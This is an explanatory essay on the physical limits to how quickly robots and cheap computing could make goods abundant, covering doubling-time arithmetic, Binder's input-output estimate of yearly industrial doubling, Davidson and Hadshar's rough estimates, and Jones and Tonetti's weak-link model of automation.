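# Physical limits on how fast robots and cheap computing can make goods abundant

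## What abundance means and how progress towards it is measured

Full automation means that AI systems and robots can do every task in physical production and cost no more than the workers they replace. It would end the shortage of workers, but it would not by itself supply the mines, power stations, factories and ports that goods come from, and those take time to build. Estimating how many years would pass between full automation and a plentiful supply of ordinary goods requires a definition of plenty that somebody could check and a way to measure how fast output is approaching it.

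### What AI and robotics leaders have promised

In Davos on 22 January 2026, Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, predicted "such an abundance of goods and services" that people would run out of things to ask a robot for (World Economic Forum transcript). He bases this on the number of robots, which he expects to exceed the number of people. He said that economic output is the average productivity of a robot times the number of robots. He gave no date in Davos, but Fortune (2026) reports that he later told *The Economist* that goods and services would be so abundant by 2036 that money would become irrelevant.

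Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, wrote in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (10 June 2025) that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. Both are inputs to production. He only infers that goods would become abundant too, writing that with those two inputs and good governance, "we can theoretically have anything else". He also sketches how this might happen. People would make the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way", and those robots would then dig and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots.

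Tesla's *Master Plan Part IV* (2025) has "sustainable abundance" as its goal and "Growth is infinite" as its first principle. It gives no quantity or date for the goal, so no one could show that Tesla had missed it.

Musk has at other times given figures for output itself, but they are inconsistent. In Saudi Arabia, he spoke of an economy potentially "ten times the size of the current global economy", according to AI News. In a post on 18 April 2026, reproduced by Barchart, he said output would become "several orders of magnitude higher than today's economy". If "several" means at least three, the second figure is at least a hundred times the first.

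### A definition of abundance

A promise that people will want for nothing is hard to test, because wants grow with supply. Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that cheap production would bring custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care within reach, and that demand for physical goods would take time to satisfy. (Binder is a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving; AGI, artificial general intelligence, is his term for AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost.)

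A fixed standard is easier to test. Ordinary goods are abundant when the world produces enough to keep every person supplied with the housing, food, transport, energy and equipment that a well-off household in a rich country has now. Binder estimates that this would take more than ten times today's physical output, so a tenfold rise is a convenient yardstick. The standard covers only capacity, so a world could meet it and still distribute the goods badly or use the capacity to make weapons.

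### Physical output and GDP

Most forecasts of AI's economic effect predict gross domestic product (GDP), the money value of what an economy produces. To remove the effect of price changes, statisticians calculate "real" GDP growth by averaging the growth rates of each good's quantity, weighted by that good's share of all spending, as *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025) explains. This method works well enough while the shares change slowly, but it can give strange results when some prices collapse.

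Real GDP growth can slow sharply while factory output keeps growing at the same rate, because each sector's growth is weighted by its share of spending. Suppose an economy spends half its money on factory goods and half on personal services such as teaching and care. Output of factory goods doubles every year and services grow by 2%, so real GDP grows by 51%, the average of 100% and 2%. If the prices of factory goods then fall so far that they take only 5% of spending, even though people buy far more of them, GDP growth drops to 6.9% while factory output still doubles every year.

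Trammell, an economist, shows that new products can cause the same problem even when machines make everything. A good has no share of spending before it exists, so the initial rise in its output from zero does not count as growth. If people then shift their spending to new goods whose output grows more slowly, GDP growth can slow even as the capacity to make every older good grows rapidly. He considers this a real and underrated possibility, but not a strong reason to expect slow GDP growth. In a later post, Trammell disputes the common view that real GDP, despite its flaws, closely tracks prosperity or technological progress. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that studies AI trends, also warns that GDP may be a poor proxy for what matters.

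Binder therefore measures physical output, the quantity of goods, materials and energy produced, instead of GDP. He expects goods to become "exponentially cheap" when machines make everything, including more machines, which would make today's prices useless as a guide.

Physical output is hard to total because tonnes of steel and numbers of shirts can't be added together. One method values everything at today's prices permanently, but a single niche product whose output soars can then dominate the total. Another method counts how many copies of today's whole basket of goods the economy could make, which grows only as fast as the slowest-growing item in the basket. This strictness is useful for judging abundance, because a household with ten cars and no roof is not well off. Every method gives the same answer if all quantities grow in the same proportion. Otherwise, it is safer to track particular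 quantities, such as kilowatt-hours, tonnes of copper or finished homes.

### Stocks and flows

A stock is an amount that exists at a given moment, and a flow is an amount per unit of time. People often confuse the two when making claims about robots.

At a session of the G20 group of large economies on 1 September 2026, Musk forecast a stock of "well over a billion humanoid robots" in ten years, according to the news agency IANS (2026). He estimated that each could produce five times as much as a human worker, so a billion of them would out-produce all humans combined. The arithmetic is correct, since a billion such robots would match the output of five billion workers, and the world's labour force is somewhat under four billion people. The conclusion depends on whether robots reach both that number and that productivity.

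Factory targets are given as the number of robots made per year. Phillips (2026), in *Musk Said Robots Will Outproduce All Humans, Then Promised Austin 30,000 Jobs*, reports that Tesla's target is a million robots a year for its first production line and roughly ten million a year for a later one. Making a billion robots would take a thousand years at the first rate and a century at the second. To make a billion in ten years, starting from almost none, the world's factories would have to average 100 million a year, including the early years in which they make very few.

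Machines also wear out. If factories make F robots a year and each robot lasts L years, the stock stops growing at F × L, because every new robot then replaces a worn-out one. Making a million robots a year, each lasting ten years, would sustain a fleet of ten million. Musk's formula from Davos relates a stock, the number of robots, to a flow, the goods they produce each year.

### One-off gains and lasting growth

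At the same G20 session, Musk said that AI could enlarge the world economy by 20 to 30%, or $20 trillion to $30 trillion a year. He probably meant a one-off gain, after which output would grow no faster than before, because IANS reports him as speaking of an increase in the global economy itself, not in its rate of growth. The Standard's *Elon Musk says AI will add US30 trillion to global economy* gives the same forecast as 20 to 30% added "to global economic growth", which a reader could easily take for a yearly rate. The dollar figures fit either reading, since 20 to 30% of today's world output is roughly that amount.

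A one-off gain of 30% in output, spread over ten years, adds about 2.7% a year and then stops, whereas growth of 30% a year for ten years multiplies output nearly fourteenfold.

Over a short period, a lasting rise in the growth rate can look like a one-time rise in output. The AI company Anthropic modelled three paths for the American economy to 2030. In the middle one, Mathrubhumi reports, AI does about half of all knowledge work, the economy grows at roughly twice its normal rate, and GDP in 2030 is 8.3% higher than it would otherwise be. That gap could widen every year if the faster growth lasts, or stay at about 8% if growth returns to its normal rate.

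### Doubling times

Lasting growth is easiest to grasp as a doubling time. If output starts at Y and grows continuously at a rate g, it reaches Y × e^(gt) after t years. Setting that equal to 2Y and solving for t gives

doubling time = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.69 / g,

with g as a decimal, so that 3% is 0.03. The number of doublings in any larger rise is the logarithm of the rise to base 2. Three doublings multiply output by eight and four by sixteen; a tenfold rise takes about 3.3. A thousandfold rise, the least that "several orders of magnitude" could reasonably mean, takes about ten.

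| Continuous growth rate | Doubling time | Time to a tenfold rise | Time to a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 23 years | 77 years | 230 years |
| 10% a year | 6.9 years | 23 years | 69 years |
| 30% a year | 2.3 years | 7.7 years | 23 years |
| 70% a year | 1 year | 3.3 years | 9.9 years |

The top row is close to the average growth of world output in the twentieth century, which was 2.8% a year according to *Eureka all day long* (2025), an article on AI and growth. The 30% row matches the threshold for "explosive growth" in gross world product used in Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). The bottom row is the yearly doubling that Binder argues for.

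Published growth rates usually compare one year's total with the previous year's. A yearly rise of r must be converted to a continuous rate of ln(1 + r) before it is used in the formula. The conversion hardly matters at 3%, but it does when growth is fast. Output that rises by 70% a year doubles in 1.3 years, and doubling every year takes a yearly rise of 100%.

The formula also helps interpret loosely worded forecasts. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* compares several. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, speaks of growth of 10 to 15% a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner of 30% or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. OODA Loop equates this with growth of 100% a year, but it could also mean two or three doublings over the decade, which would need a continuous rate of only 14 to 21%,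 not far from Amodei's range.

The table assumes that the whole economy grows at the stated rate, but automated factories would start as a tiny part of it. If they began by making a thousandth as much as the rest of the economy and doubled their output every year, they would take ten years to match what the rest makes today. Musk said at the G20 that robots building robots would start slowly and then expand fast. Binder also expects total production to take several years to double for the first time.

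### From information to physical work

By late 2026, robots do little physical work compared with what AI does with information. AI systems solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, and Binder notes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Industrial arms have surpassed the human arm in force and precision for over half a century, but people have had to program every motion in advance. Newer systems that learn from recordings of human operators can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. In a talk that Shimabukuro (2025) transcribed in November 2025, Musk said that there were "no useful humanoid robots at this point". Two months later, in Davos, he said that Optimus, Tesla's humanoid, was doing simple tasks in the company's factory. On 3 December 2026 he told shareholders to expect a "very useful robot", made at scale, in roughly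 the fourth quarter of 2027. KSL's *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet* adds that some basic features of Optimus are still under development and that there are not yet enough chips and parts for wide-scale production.

The gap may close quickly. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because such jobs already demand real-time control and spatial reasoning. Remote-controlled manipulators, which have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, show that a machine under competent control can do skilled work. But the robots would still have to be built. Epoch AI complains that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but very little about how hard particular technologies would be to build. The difficulty of making ordinary goods has been similarly neglected.

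Energy, materials, factory output and logistics limit how fast machines and goods could multiply. Musk told the Davos audience that electrical power was the limiting factor for deploying AI, and factories and mines need power too. Metals and fuels have to be extracted from the ground. Factory output, or throughput, is the number of robots, chips and machine tools that existing plants can make in a year. Logistics covers the time that parts and equipment take to arrive, and the risk that a single supplier fails. How slowly technologies spread is a separate question. Even after factories can make a working machine in quantity, it may take years for most of the firms and households that could use it to adopt it.

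## How fast an automated economy could copy itself

Binder estimates that physical output could double about once a year. The estimate starts from the fact that a company building a second factory today also needs a second workforce, which it can't manufacture. Under full automation the workers are machines, so industry can make them along with everything else a new factory needs. Growth then depends on how quickly industry can use its existing machines, buildings and power plants to produce a second set.

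### The argument for yearly doubling

An industrial explosion is the proposed feedback in which automated factories build more automated factories. For it to double output every year, four things have to be true:

1. Machines can do every task that production needs.
2. Industry can produce every other input, from electricity to copper, in growing amounts.
3. New factories, mines and power plants take months to build.
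4. Their owners reinvest most of the output in more capacity.

If people still have to do some task, or the supply of some input can't grow, that task or input eventually limits everything else. If power plants take five years to build, an economy doubling every year would have most of its capital in unfinished projects. And if owners consume half of what they make, growth roughly halves.

Binder calculates how fast an automated economy could copy itself if the premises hold. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, accepts that this shows an industrial explosion is possible but thinks it is very little evidence of how likely one is. That is fair, since the likelihood depends on whether the premises hold.

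### Which tasks machines would have to do

An economy that only has to copy itself can do without many of today's jobs. In the fifth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the series of posts behind his article, Binder works out which occupations such an economy would need. Construction and heavy-industry trades dominate the list, while waiters, doctors, teachers and lawyers are not on it. He then splits the remaining jobs into tasks using O*NET, an American database of what each occupation involves.

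More than half of this work either would be unnecessary without human workers or could be done from a desk anywhere. Another 6% is operating machines such as cranes and lorries, and 8% is reading instruments or inspecting things. The remaining third needs movement and manual skill. Factories account for half of that manual work, outdoor sites for 32%, and maintenance and repair for 18%.

Experts disagree most about robot hands. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that no robot hand has yet shown general dexterity, and that today's humanoids won't learn it because they lack anything like the 17,000 or so touch receptors in a human hand. Binder agrees that robot hands are worse than human ones but thinks production can do without good hands. People farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers operated by a cable, and a robot can have its tool bolted on instead of gripping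 it.

Binder's case is strongest for new factories, which engineers can design around the robots. It is weaker for repairs, because faults are unpredictable and often sit in cramped places. People also still do most assembly of wire harnesses, the bundles of cable inside cars and machines, because floppy cables are hard for robots to route. For construction, Binder relies on a general judgement that the work is coarse enough for machines, rather than grading each task. Repair is only about 6% of the tasks on his list, but even a small share of tasks can hold back the rest if no machine can do them.

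### Input-output tables

Estimating how fast industry could copy itself requires knowing what each part of it uses. An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry to make its products. Aluminium smelters, for example, buy electricity and ore, and aircraft makers buy aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder recounts that in 1945 Leontief used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used it to study how quickly industry could rearm.

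The tables also capture indirect needs. Making a lorry takes steel, making steel takes electricity, and generating electricity takes turbines made of steel. Adding up such chains by hand would never end, but a computer can solve for all the industries at once.

These purchases are flows, which industries use up as they produce. Growth also depends on the capital stock, because a steel mill needs its furnaces before it can make any steel. Companion tables record each American industry's stock of equipment and buildings and how fast it wears out.

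### The von Neumann growth rate

The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow with given production methods if it reinvests all its output. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate it. An example with two goods shows how it works.

Suppose an economy makes only machines and power capacity, and nothing wears out. To produce either good, it needs some of both already in place:

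| To produce each year | Machines in place | Power units in place |
|---|---|---|
| One machine | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One unit of power capacity | 1 | 0.5 |

An economy with 141 machines and 100 power units can make about 117 machines and 83 power units a year. Making the new machines takes about 58 of the existing machines and 58 of the power units, and building power capacity takes the rest. Both stocks grow at 83% a year, so their ratio stays the same and the economy can keep growing at that rate. Output doubles in 0.69 / 0.83 = 0.84 years, or ten months.

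An economy's starting mix of capital affects how fast it can double. If it had 141 machines and 50 power units, at least 41 machines would stand idle until it had built more power capacity. The real economy has plenty of shops and offices but few machine-tool factories, which is one reason Binder expects its first doubling to take several years.

The growth rate can also be read directly from the table. Write the requirements as a matrix B, with one column for each product:

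B = [ 0.5  1 ; 0.5  0.5 ]

Multiplying B by a list of yearly outputs, x, gives the stocks needed to produce them. For one mix of outputs, the stock needed of each good is the same multiple of its yearly output, so Bx = λx. The multiple λ is the largest eigenvalue of B. Here it solves λ² − λ − 0.25 = 0, which gives λ = (1 + √2) / 2 ≈ 1.21. The economy must hold 1.21 years of output as capital, and it grows at a rate of 1 / λ ≈ 0.83 a year.

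Now suppose each unit of power capacity needs two machines instead of one. The eigenvalue rises to 1.5, growth falls to 0.67, and the doubling time rises to twelve and a half months. Growth drops by only a fifth, even though one requirement has doubled, because the other requirements have not changed and the economy can adapt by keeping two machines for each power unit instead of 1.4. For the same reason, a large cost increase in one small industry often has little effect on the growth rate of a whole economy.

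A real economy also uses up materials and wears out its equipment. If each industry's output is an entry in the list x, steady growth at rate g requires

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Ax is what industries use up in production, Dx replaces worn-out capital, and gBx is new capital. In the two-good example, A and D are zero. If a tenth of all its machines and power units wore out every year, its growth rate would fall from 0.83 to 0.73.

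### Binder's calculation for American industry

In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder solves this equation for 398 American industries, using the 2017 tables, the latest that are this detailed. He includes the public roads, water systems and power utilities that private industry relies on, which raises the capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. He assumes that every industry keeps its 2017 production methods, with machines in place of workers, and that the economy has no imports or exports. He also assumes that the economy has already reached the mix of industries that grows fastest.

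In that mix, construction makes up 19.5% of output, up from 4.7% in the present economy, and machinery makes up 17.1%, up from 1.1%. Robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%. Consumer goods almost disappear because they don't help build more factories.

Growth depends heavily on how many hours equipment runs, so Binder compares four levels of use:

- Current use is what American plants report now.
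- At full production, no machine stands idle during the hours that a plant already staffs.
- Emergency use means running day and night, as in wartime, with normal stops for maintenance, tool changes and cooling.
- At 168 hours a week, nothing ever stops, which is a theoretical maximum.

The table below gives his annual growth rates, with doubling times in months in brackets. Each row includes the adjustments in the rows above it.

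| | Current use | Full production | Emergency use | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 (14) | 0.77 (11) | 0.85 (10) | 1.38 (6) |
| With the cost of robots and computing | 0.56 (15) | 0.72 (12) | 0.79 (11) | 1.26 (7) |
| With mining and fuel needing twice the capital | 0.51 (16) | 0.64 (13) | 0.70 (12) | 1.20 (7) |
| With construction and delivery delays | 0.45 (18) | 0.55 (15) | 0.59 (14) | 0.95 (9) |
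| With part of output consumed | 0.23 (36) | 0.30 (28) | 0.32 (26) | 0.57 (15) |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns, since robots could do maintenance faster than people but cutting tools would still wear out. On that assumption, output doubles every 9 to 14 months if the economy reinvests everything, and every 15 to 26 months if people consume as much as a standard economic model of saving predicts. "About once a year" is therefore a fair summary of what the machinery could do, but doubling might take nearer two years if people also consume some of the output.

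The figures for round-the-clock running assume that a machine lasts the same number of years however heavily it is used. This is reasonable for pipelines and buildings, which decay mostly because of the weather. Binder calculates that if all equipment wore out in proportion to use, growth would be about 2.5 percentage points lower at emergency use and 9 points lower at the theoretical maximum, neither of which changes the overall result much.

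The result also holds outside the United States. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser tables of 45 industries. He considers the data for Britain and Ireland unreliable. Without them, the growth rates range from 0.39 per year in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54, a doubling time of 1.3 years. He found no reliable data for China, the largest manufacturer, but expects that growth there would be somewhat faster because its industry uses more labour and less machinery.

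### What it costs to replace a worker

Robots add little to Binder's doubling times because he expects them to be cheap compared with the work they do. His central case is a robot that costs $30,000 and replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour. Running all 8,760 hours of the year, it does $262,800 worth of work. Its payback time is

$30,000 / $262,800 = 0.114 years, or about six weeks.

The calculation leaves room for error. According to Binder, general-purpose humanoids currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars because companies make so few of them. A $100,000 robot would pay for itself in 20 weeks, or in 40 weeks if it worked at half a person's pace. The $30 hourly wage is a less stable assumption. Once robots are plentiful, nobody will pay that much for work a robot can do, so the financial payback time applies only to early buyers.

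The number of robots could not double every six weeks. Robots supply labour, but making more of them also takes motors, metal, electricity and factories, and industry has to expand all of these. This is why Binder's economy needs about a year to copy itself, even though its workers pay for themselves in weeks.

Every automated worker also needs computing power, and the cost of that is much more uncertain. Binder starts from an estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith that 10^15 calculations a second are probably enough to match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips does about thirty times that. Because it can run around the clock, it could replace about 130 people who each work 2,000 hours a year. With its share of the building, cooling and power supply, the server costs about $425,000, or roughly $3,300 for each worker replaced. But Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of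 magnitude. If the true requirement were a hundred times the central figure, the equipment for one worker would cost about $330,000.

Binder also tests what happens if robot bodies cost ten times as much and each worker's replacement needs ten times as much computing. At current use, growth falls from 0.56 to 0.33 and the doubling time rises to 2.1 years. At emergency use, the doubling time rises to 1.5 years. In his later article, Binder writes that even a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly. That understates the effect, since growth at current use drops by about two-fifths, but the economy would still double many times faster than today's. In a reply to readers, Binder, posting as djbinder, concedes that growth could slow considerably if computing costs were a thousand times higher than he estimates, though he expects the slowdown to be short because the cost of running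 AI will keep falling.

### Davidson and Hadshar's estimate

Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar doubling time with much simpler arithmetic in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note published by the research organisation Forethought. Both their estimates assume present-day physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to direct it.

In one estimate, Davidson and Hadshar compare the yearly output of American factories with the value of the factories themselves. In 2022 the country's manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate, they would take about two years to produce as much capital as they use. Davidson and Hadshar accept that this ignores the cost of labour, but expect the gain from running day and night to outweigh it. They then suppose that better management by AI could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, and conclude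 that it would be a year or less.

The two-year starting point is, if anything, too slow, because it is the time a fixed set of factories would take to produce its own value. If each new factory begins producing as soon as it is finished, growth compounds at 2.6 / 5.4 = 0.48 a year and output doubles in 1.4 years, ignoring wear. But the gain from better management is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it.

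The other estimate begins with a robot's payback time. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that a robot does six times as much work, because it works three times the hours and matches workers who are twice as productive as the average. A robot that costs $100,000 would then pay for itself in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar then explain why robots would multiply more slowly than that. A robot's price today includes only a small part of the factory's cost, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots is to double in one year, the factory has to earn back its cost in one year, which makes that part of the price ten times as large. Building factories in weeks instead of a year or two would cost more still. These corrections lengthen the doubling time to between one and two years. Free AI labour for design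 and management might shorten it to about a year, though they trust this estimate less than the one based on factory output.

The agreement with Binder's result is some reassurance that this large and complicated calculation contains no gross error, but it is weak evidence beyond that. Binder was one of the two people who suggested comparing factory output with factory value, and both calculations use data from the same American statistical agency. Both also treat today's industry as a guide to an automated one, so they would share any mistake in doing so.

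### Production without people

Binder's estimates so far include costs that firms incur only because they employ people. A mining company, for example, pays for lunches, payroll software, managers' offices and lorry cabs, and factories have locker rooms and car parks. Later in the series, he removes these costs industry by industry. With equipment at emergency use and delays as short as he thinks feasible, this raises growth from 0.68 to 0.88 a year and cuts the doubling time from about twelve months to nine and a half. The biggest savings come from offices and other commercial buildings.

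He considers this the most certain of several possible gains. An automated economy might also run every plant nearly as well as the best ones, build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and use more robot labour and less other machinery. Together these changes would raise growth to between 1.28 and 1.41 a year.

Older production methods could also help. American industry has spent decades replacing workers with machines, which raises output per worker but uses more capital per tonne of steel. When Binder applied his free-labour calculation to tables going back to 1947, he found that the potential growth rate had more than halved since then. With cheap robot labour, a labour-intensive 1940s mill could again be the better choice. Combining the best methods of each period with most of the other changes gives a growth rate of 1.69 to 1.84 a year. Binder's overall central range is 1 to 2 a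 year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

The upper part of that range is less reliable than the yearly doubling. Binder used the AI model Claude to estimate how far engineers could cut the cost of each type of equipment, and no measurements support the figures. He also did not recalculate the effect of poorer ores and scarcer fuels for the new methods. Leaving out offices and payroll departments is much easier to defend, since a plant without employees doesn't need them.

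### Where the method could go wrong

Measuring physical growth in dollars does not by itself distort the result. In the two-good example, suppose a machine costs $2 and a unit of power capacity costs $1. Each dollar's worth of power capacity then needs $2 of machines in place, and each dollar's worth of machines needs 25 cents of power capacity. The largest eigenvalue is still 1.21, because changing the prices changes only the units, not the physical requirements.

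Doubling times estimated from dollar figures are unreliable when companies record income in one country and make the goods in another. Ireland appears able to double its output in about seven months because multinational companies book profits there that they earn with factories elsewhere. A milder version of this problem could affect American industries whose firms design products at home and have them made abroad. Their sales would be large relative to their domestic equipment, so the estimated doubling time would be too short.

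The calculation treats the economy as closed, with no foreign trade. That is correct for the world as a whole, but for the United States alone it could bias the result in either direction. Growth could be faster than calculated because imports could relieve shortages, or slower because the calculation assumes the country can make everything it now buys from foreign specialists.

Assuming fixed production methods mostly makes the estimate too slow. The equation allows no substitution, so Binder's factories keep using copper even when aluminium would do. It also leaves out new technology and savings from larger volumes. Judging from how costs have fallen in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect these improvements to double the growth rate of the robot population after it has doubled one to five times.

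Assuming fixed methods makes the estimate too fast in other ways. Miners have to dig poorer ore as they extract more, which Binder allows for only roughly. Companies also chose today's methods to suit construction at today's pace, and a builder who has to finish in a quarter of the time may need more equipment to build the same factory. Binder's tables count only equipment and structures as capital, so they treat land and factories' inventories of parts and materials as free.

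Dividing the economy into fewer industries lowers the calculated growth rate. Coarse categories blend industries that need little capital with others that need a lot, so the calculation can't give more weight to those that need little. The American growth rate is 0.54 with 45 industries and 0.61 with 398. Finer tables would probably raise it further.

But the equation treats an industry's output as a single good that grows at a single rate, which can hide a product that is far harder to make than the rest. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that advanced chips might be such a product, because the chip industry is very complex and takes a long time to expand. Binder replied that chips need only a small share of the economy's capital and that a larger chip industry could make up for long delays. He added that he had not investigated in detail and might have missed a bottleneck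 "hidden within a larger sector".

His reply accounts for the cost of a scarce part better than for limits on its supply. A component that makes up a thousandth of an industry's sales barely affects the calculated growth rate, even at several times the price. But if its makers can raise production by only 20% a year, output of the machines that need it can't grow faster than that for long unless engineers learn to use less of it or replace it.

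## Bottlenecks: when one scarce input holds back the rest

Binder's yearly doubling depends first on machines being able to do every task in production. If people still had to do a few tasks, the slowdown would depend on how well the economy could work around them. A builder short of copper pipe can use plastic, but can't finish the house without an electrician. A bottleneck, or weak link, is an input or task so hard to replace that its scarcity limits total output no matter how plentiful everything else is. Economists also speak of "O-ring" production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

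### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily one input can replace another. If an input's price rises 1% relative to the others, producers use about σ% less of it relative to them. When σ is zero, they can't change the proportions at all. For example, if each lorry needs a driver, a second lorry without one carries nothing. When σ is below one, the scarcest input limits output however much of the other inputs producers add, but this limit disappears when σ is one or higher.

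The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another. Leaving out the weights for each task's importance, their production function is

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1)),

where Y is total output and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task done. Within a single task, machines and workers are interchangeable, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Automation means that a task passes from workers to machines.

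At σ = 0.5 every exponent is −1, and with two tasks the function becomes

1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂.

With two units of each task, output is 1. With a million units of the first task and still two of the second, output rises to just under 2, and it can't reach 2 without more of the second task.

### What a free input is worth

The same equation shows what happens when one task becomes free and unlimited. At σ = 0.5, a task's share of all costs, s, equals its term on the right divided by the whole. An unlimited supply shrinks that term to zero and leaves (1 − s)/Y, so output rises to Y/(1 − s). For other elasticities, Jones and Tonetti derive the general form:

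gain in output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 30% | 1.09 | 1.17 | 1.43 | 2.9 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The top row describes software, which is about 2% of American GDP. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that infinite software would therefore make the country only about 2% richer. The choice of elasticity hardly matters in that row, but in the bottom row the same degree of automation could double output or multiply it by thousands, depending on that choice.

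Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a larger case from the published version of Jones's essay, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour. Jones takes this labour to be half of the economy's inputs. GDP would rise by 19% if the elasticity of substitution were 0.2, and would double if it were 0.5.

Jones and Tonetti give two reasons for choosing a low elasticity of substitution between tasks (0.3 in their March 2026 version). First, most studies of how readily firms replace workers with machines find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7, and the elasticity between tasks should be lower still, because some of that replacement comes from automating new tasks. Second, the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3% to 3.0%, even though a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors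 as in the 1970s. If firms could easily substitute computing for other inputs, they would have bought so much of it that its share rose.

### How quickly machines have taken over tasks

Jones and Tonetti had to measure past automation before they could forecast more of it, and no statistical agency records it. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 tasks that each industry has needed throughout the past several decades, and to estimate how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They took over an average of 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, compared with 4.2% in computer manufacturing.

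Jones and Tonetti combine these estimates with official data on output, wages and capital, and infer that machines have improved at a given task at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have. They also calculate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, private business would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Most of the benefit came from putting machines to work on new tasks, because the tasks that people still did soon limited the gains from improving machines at the old ones.

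These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of past automation rates, which Jones and Tonetti called the key "weak link" in their results in their January version. In their March check, the machines' 3.6-point advantage shrinks to 0.1 points if the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported.

### Simulated growth

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with a feedback loop in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. In one scenario, automation continues as it has in American business as a whole. In the other, which Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

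Jones presented the newest full set of results in slides in May 2026. In the simulation where past trends continue, growth rises slowly from 2% a year to 3% over the century, and average income in 2060 is 15% higher than it would be with steady growth. In the faster simulation, growth reaches 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040, when average income is about three times what it would be with steady growth. Its dates are too early because it starts with growth of 4.7%, more than twice the real rate. But even at 13% a year, output would take five or six years to double.

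What happens in the long run depends on whether people keep any task at all. Suppose they keep 3% of tasks for ever. Machines eventually do everything else in unlimited amounts, and output settles at

Y = A × L,

where L is the number of workers and A is their productivity at the tasks they have left. Investing in more machines no longer raises output. Growth falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year, a figure they chose by introspection.

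If machines take over every task, output becomes

Y = B × K,

where K is the stock of machines and B is their productivity. Doubling K now doubles output, as in Binder's self-copying economy, where B stays constant. In Jones and Tonetti's model, research also keeps raising B, so growth itself speeds up without limit. In the March version of the faster simulation, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, by which point the model has obviously stopped describing a physical economy.

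This is why growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links. As long as even one essential task needs people, the number of people limits output. There is also little warning before growth explodes. In the slower simulation, the growth path looks the same for 75 years whether or not some tasks permanently need people.

Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that people will probably do for decades: comforting a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. Only the rewiring is clearly part of physical production. Care and teaching are not on Binder's list of necessary occupations, so many of the weak links that hold down GDP would not hold down factory output. But rewiring an old building resembles the repair work that is hardest for robots. Industry also needs drivers,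 and Jones points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after the 2005 desert race for robot cars organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency.

### Moving people to the tasks that are left

The gains in the table assume that people do the same amount of work on the remaining tasks, but automation frees workers to do more. If machines took over 19 of every 20 equally large tasks and all the workers moved to the twentieth, they could do twenty times as much of it. Output could then rise twentyfold even at σ = 0, where tasks can't replace one another.

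Jones and Tonetti's own equations include this effect. When a share b of equal tasks passes from workers to machines that can do them in unlimited amounts, and the workers spread themselves over the rest, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − b))^(1/(1−σ)).

For b = 0.95 and σ = 0.3, that is 72, compared with 3.6 if the workers stay where they are.

Goods can therefore become abundant even if people still do some of the work. For output to rise tenfold, machines need to take over about 90% of human work, provided the people released can do the remaining tenth. Repair makes up about 6% of the tasks on Binder's list. If people had to keep doing all of it, and everyone in the other listed jobs retrained as a repairer, output could still rise about seventeenfold. If output doubled every year, the shortage of repairers would stop growth after about four years.

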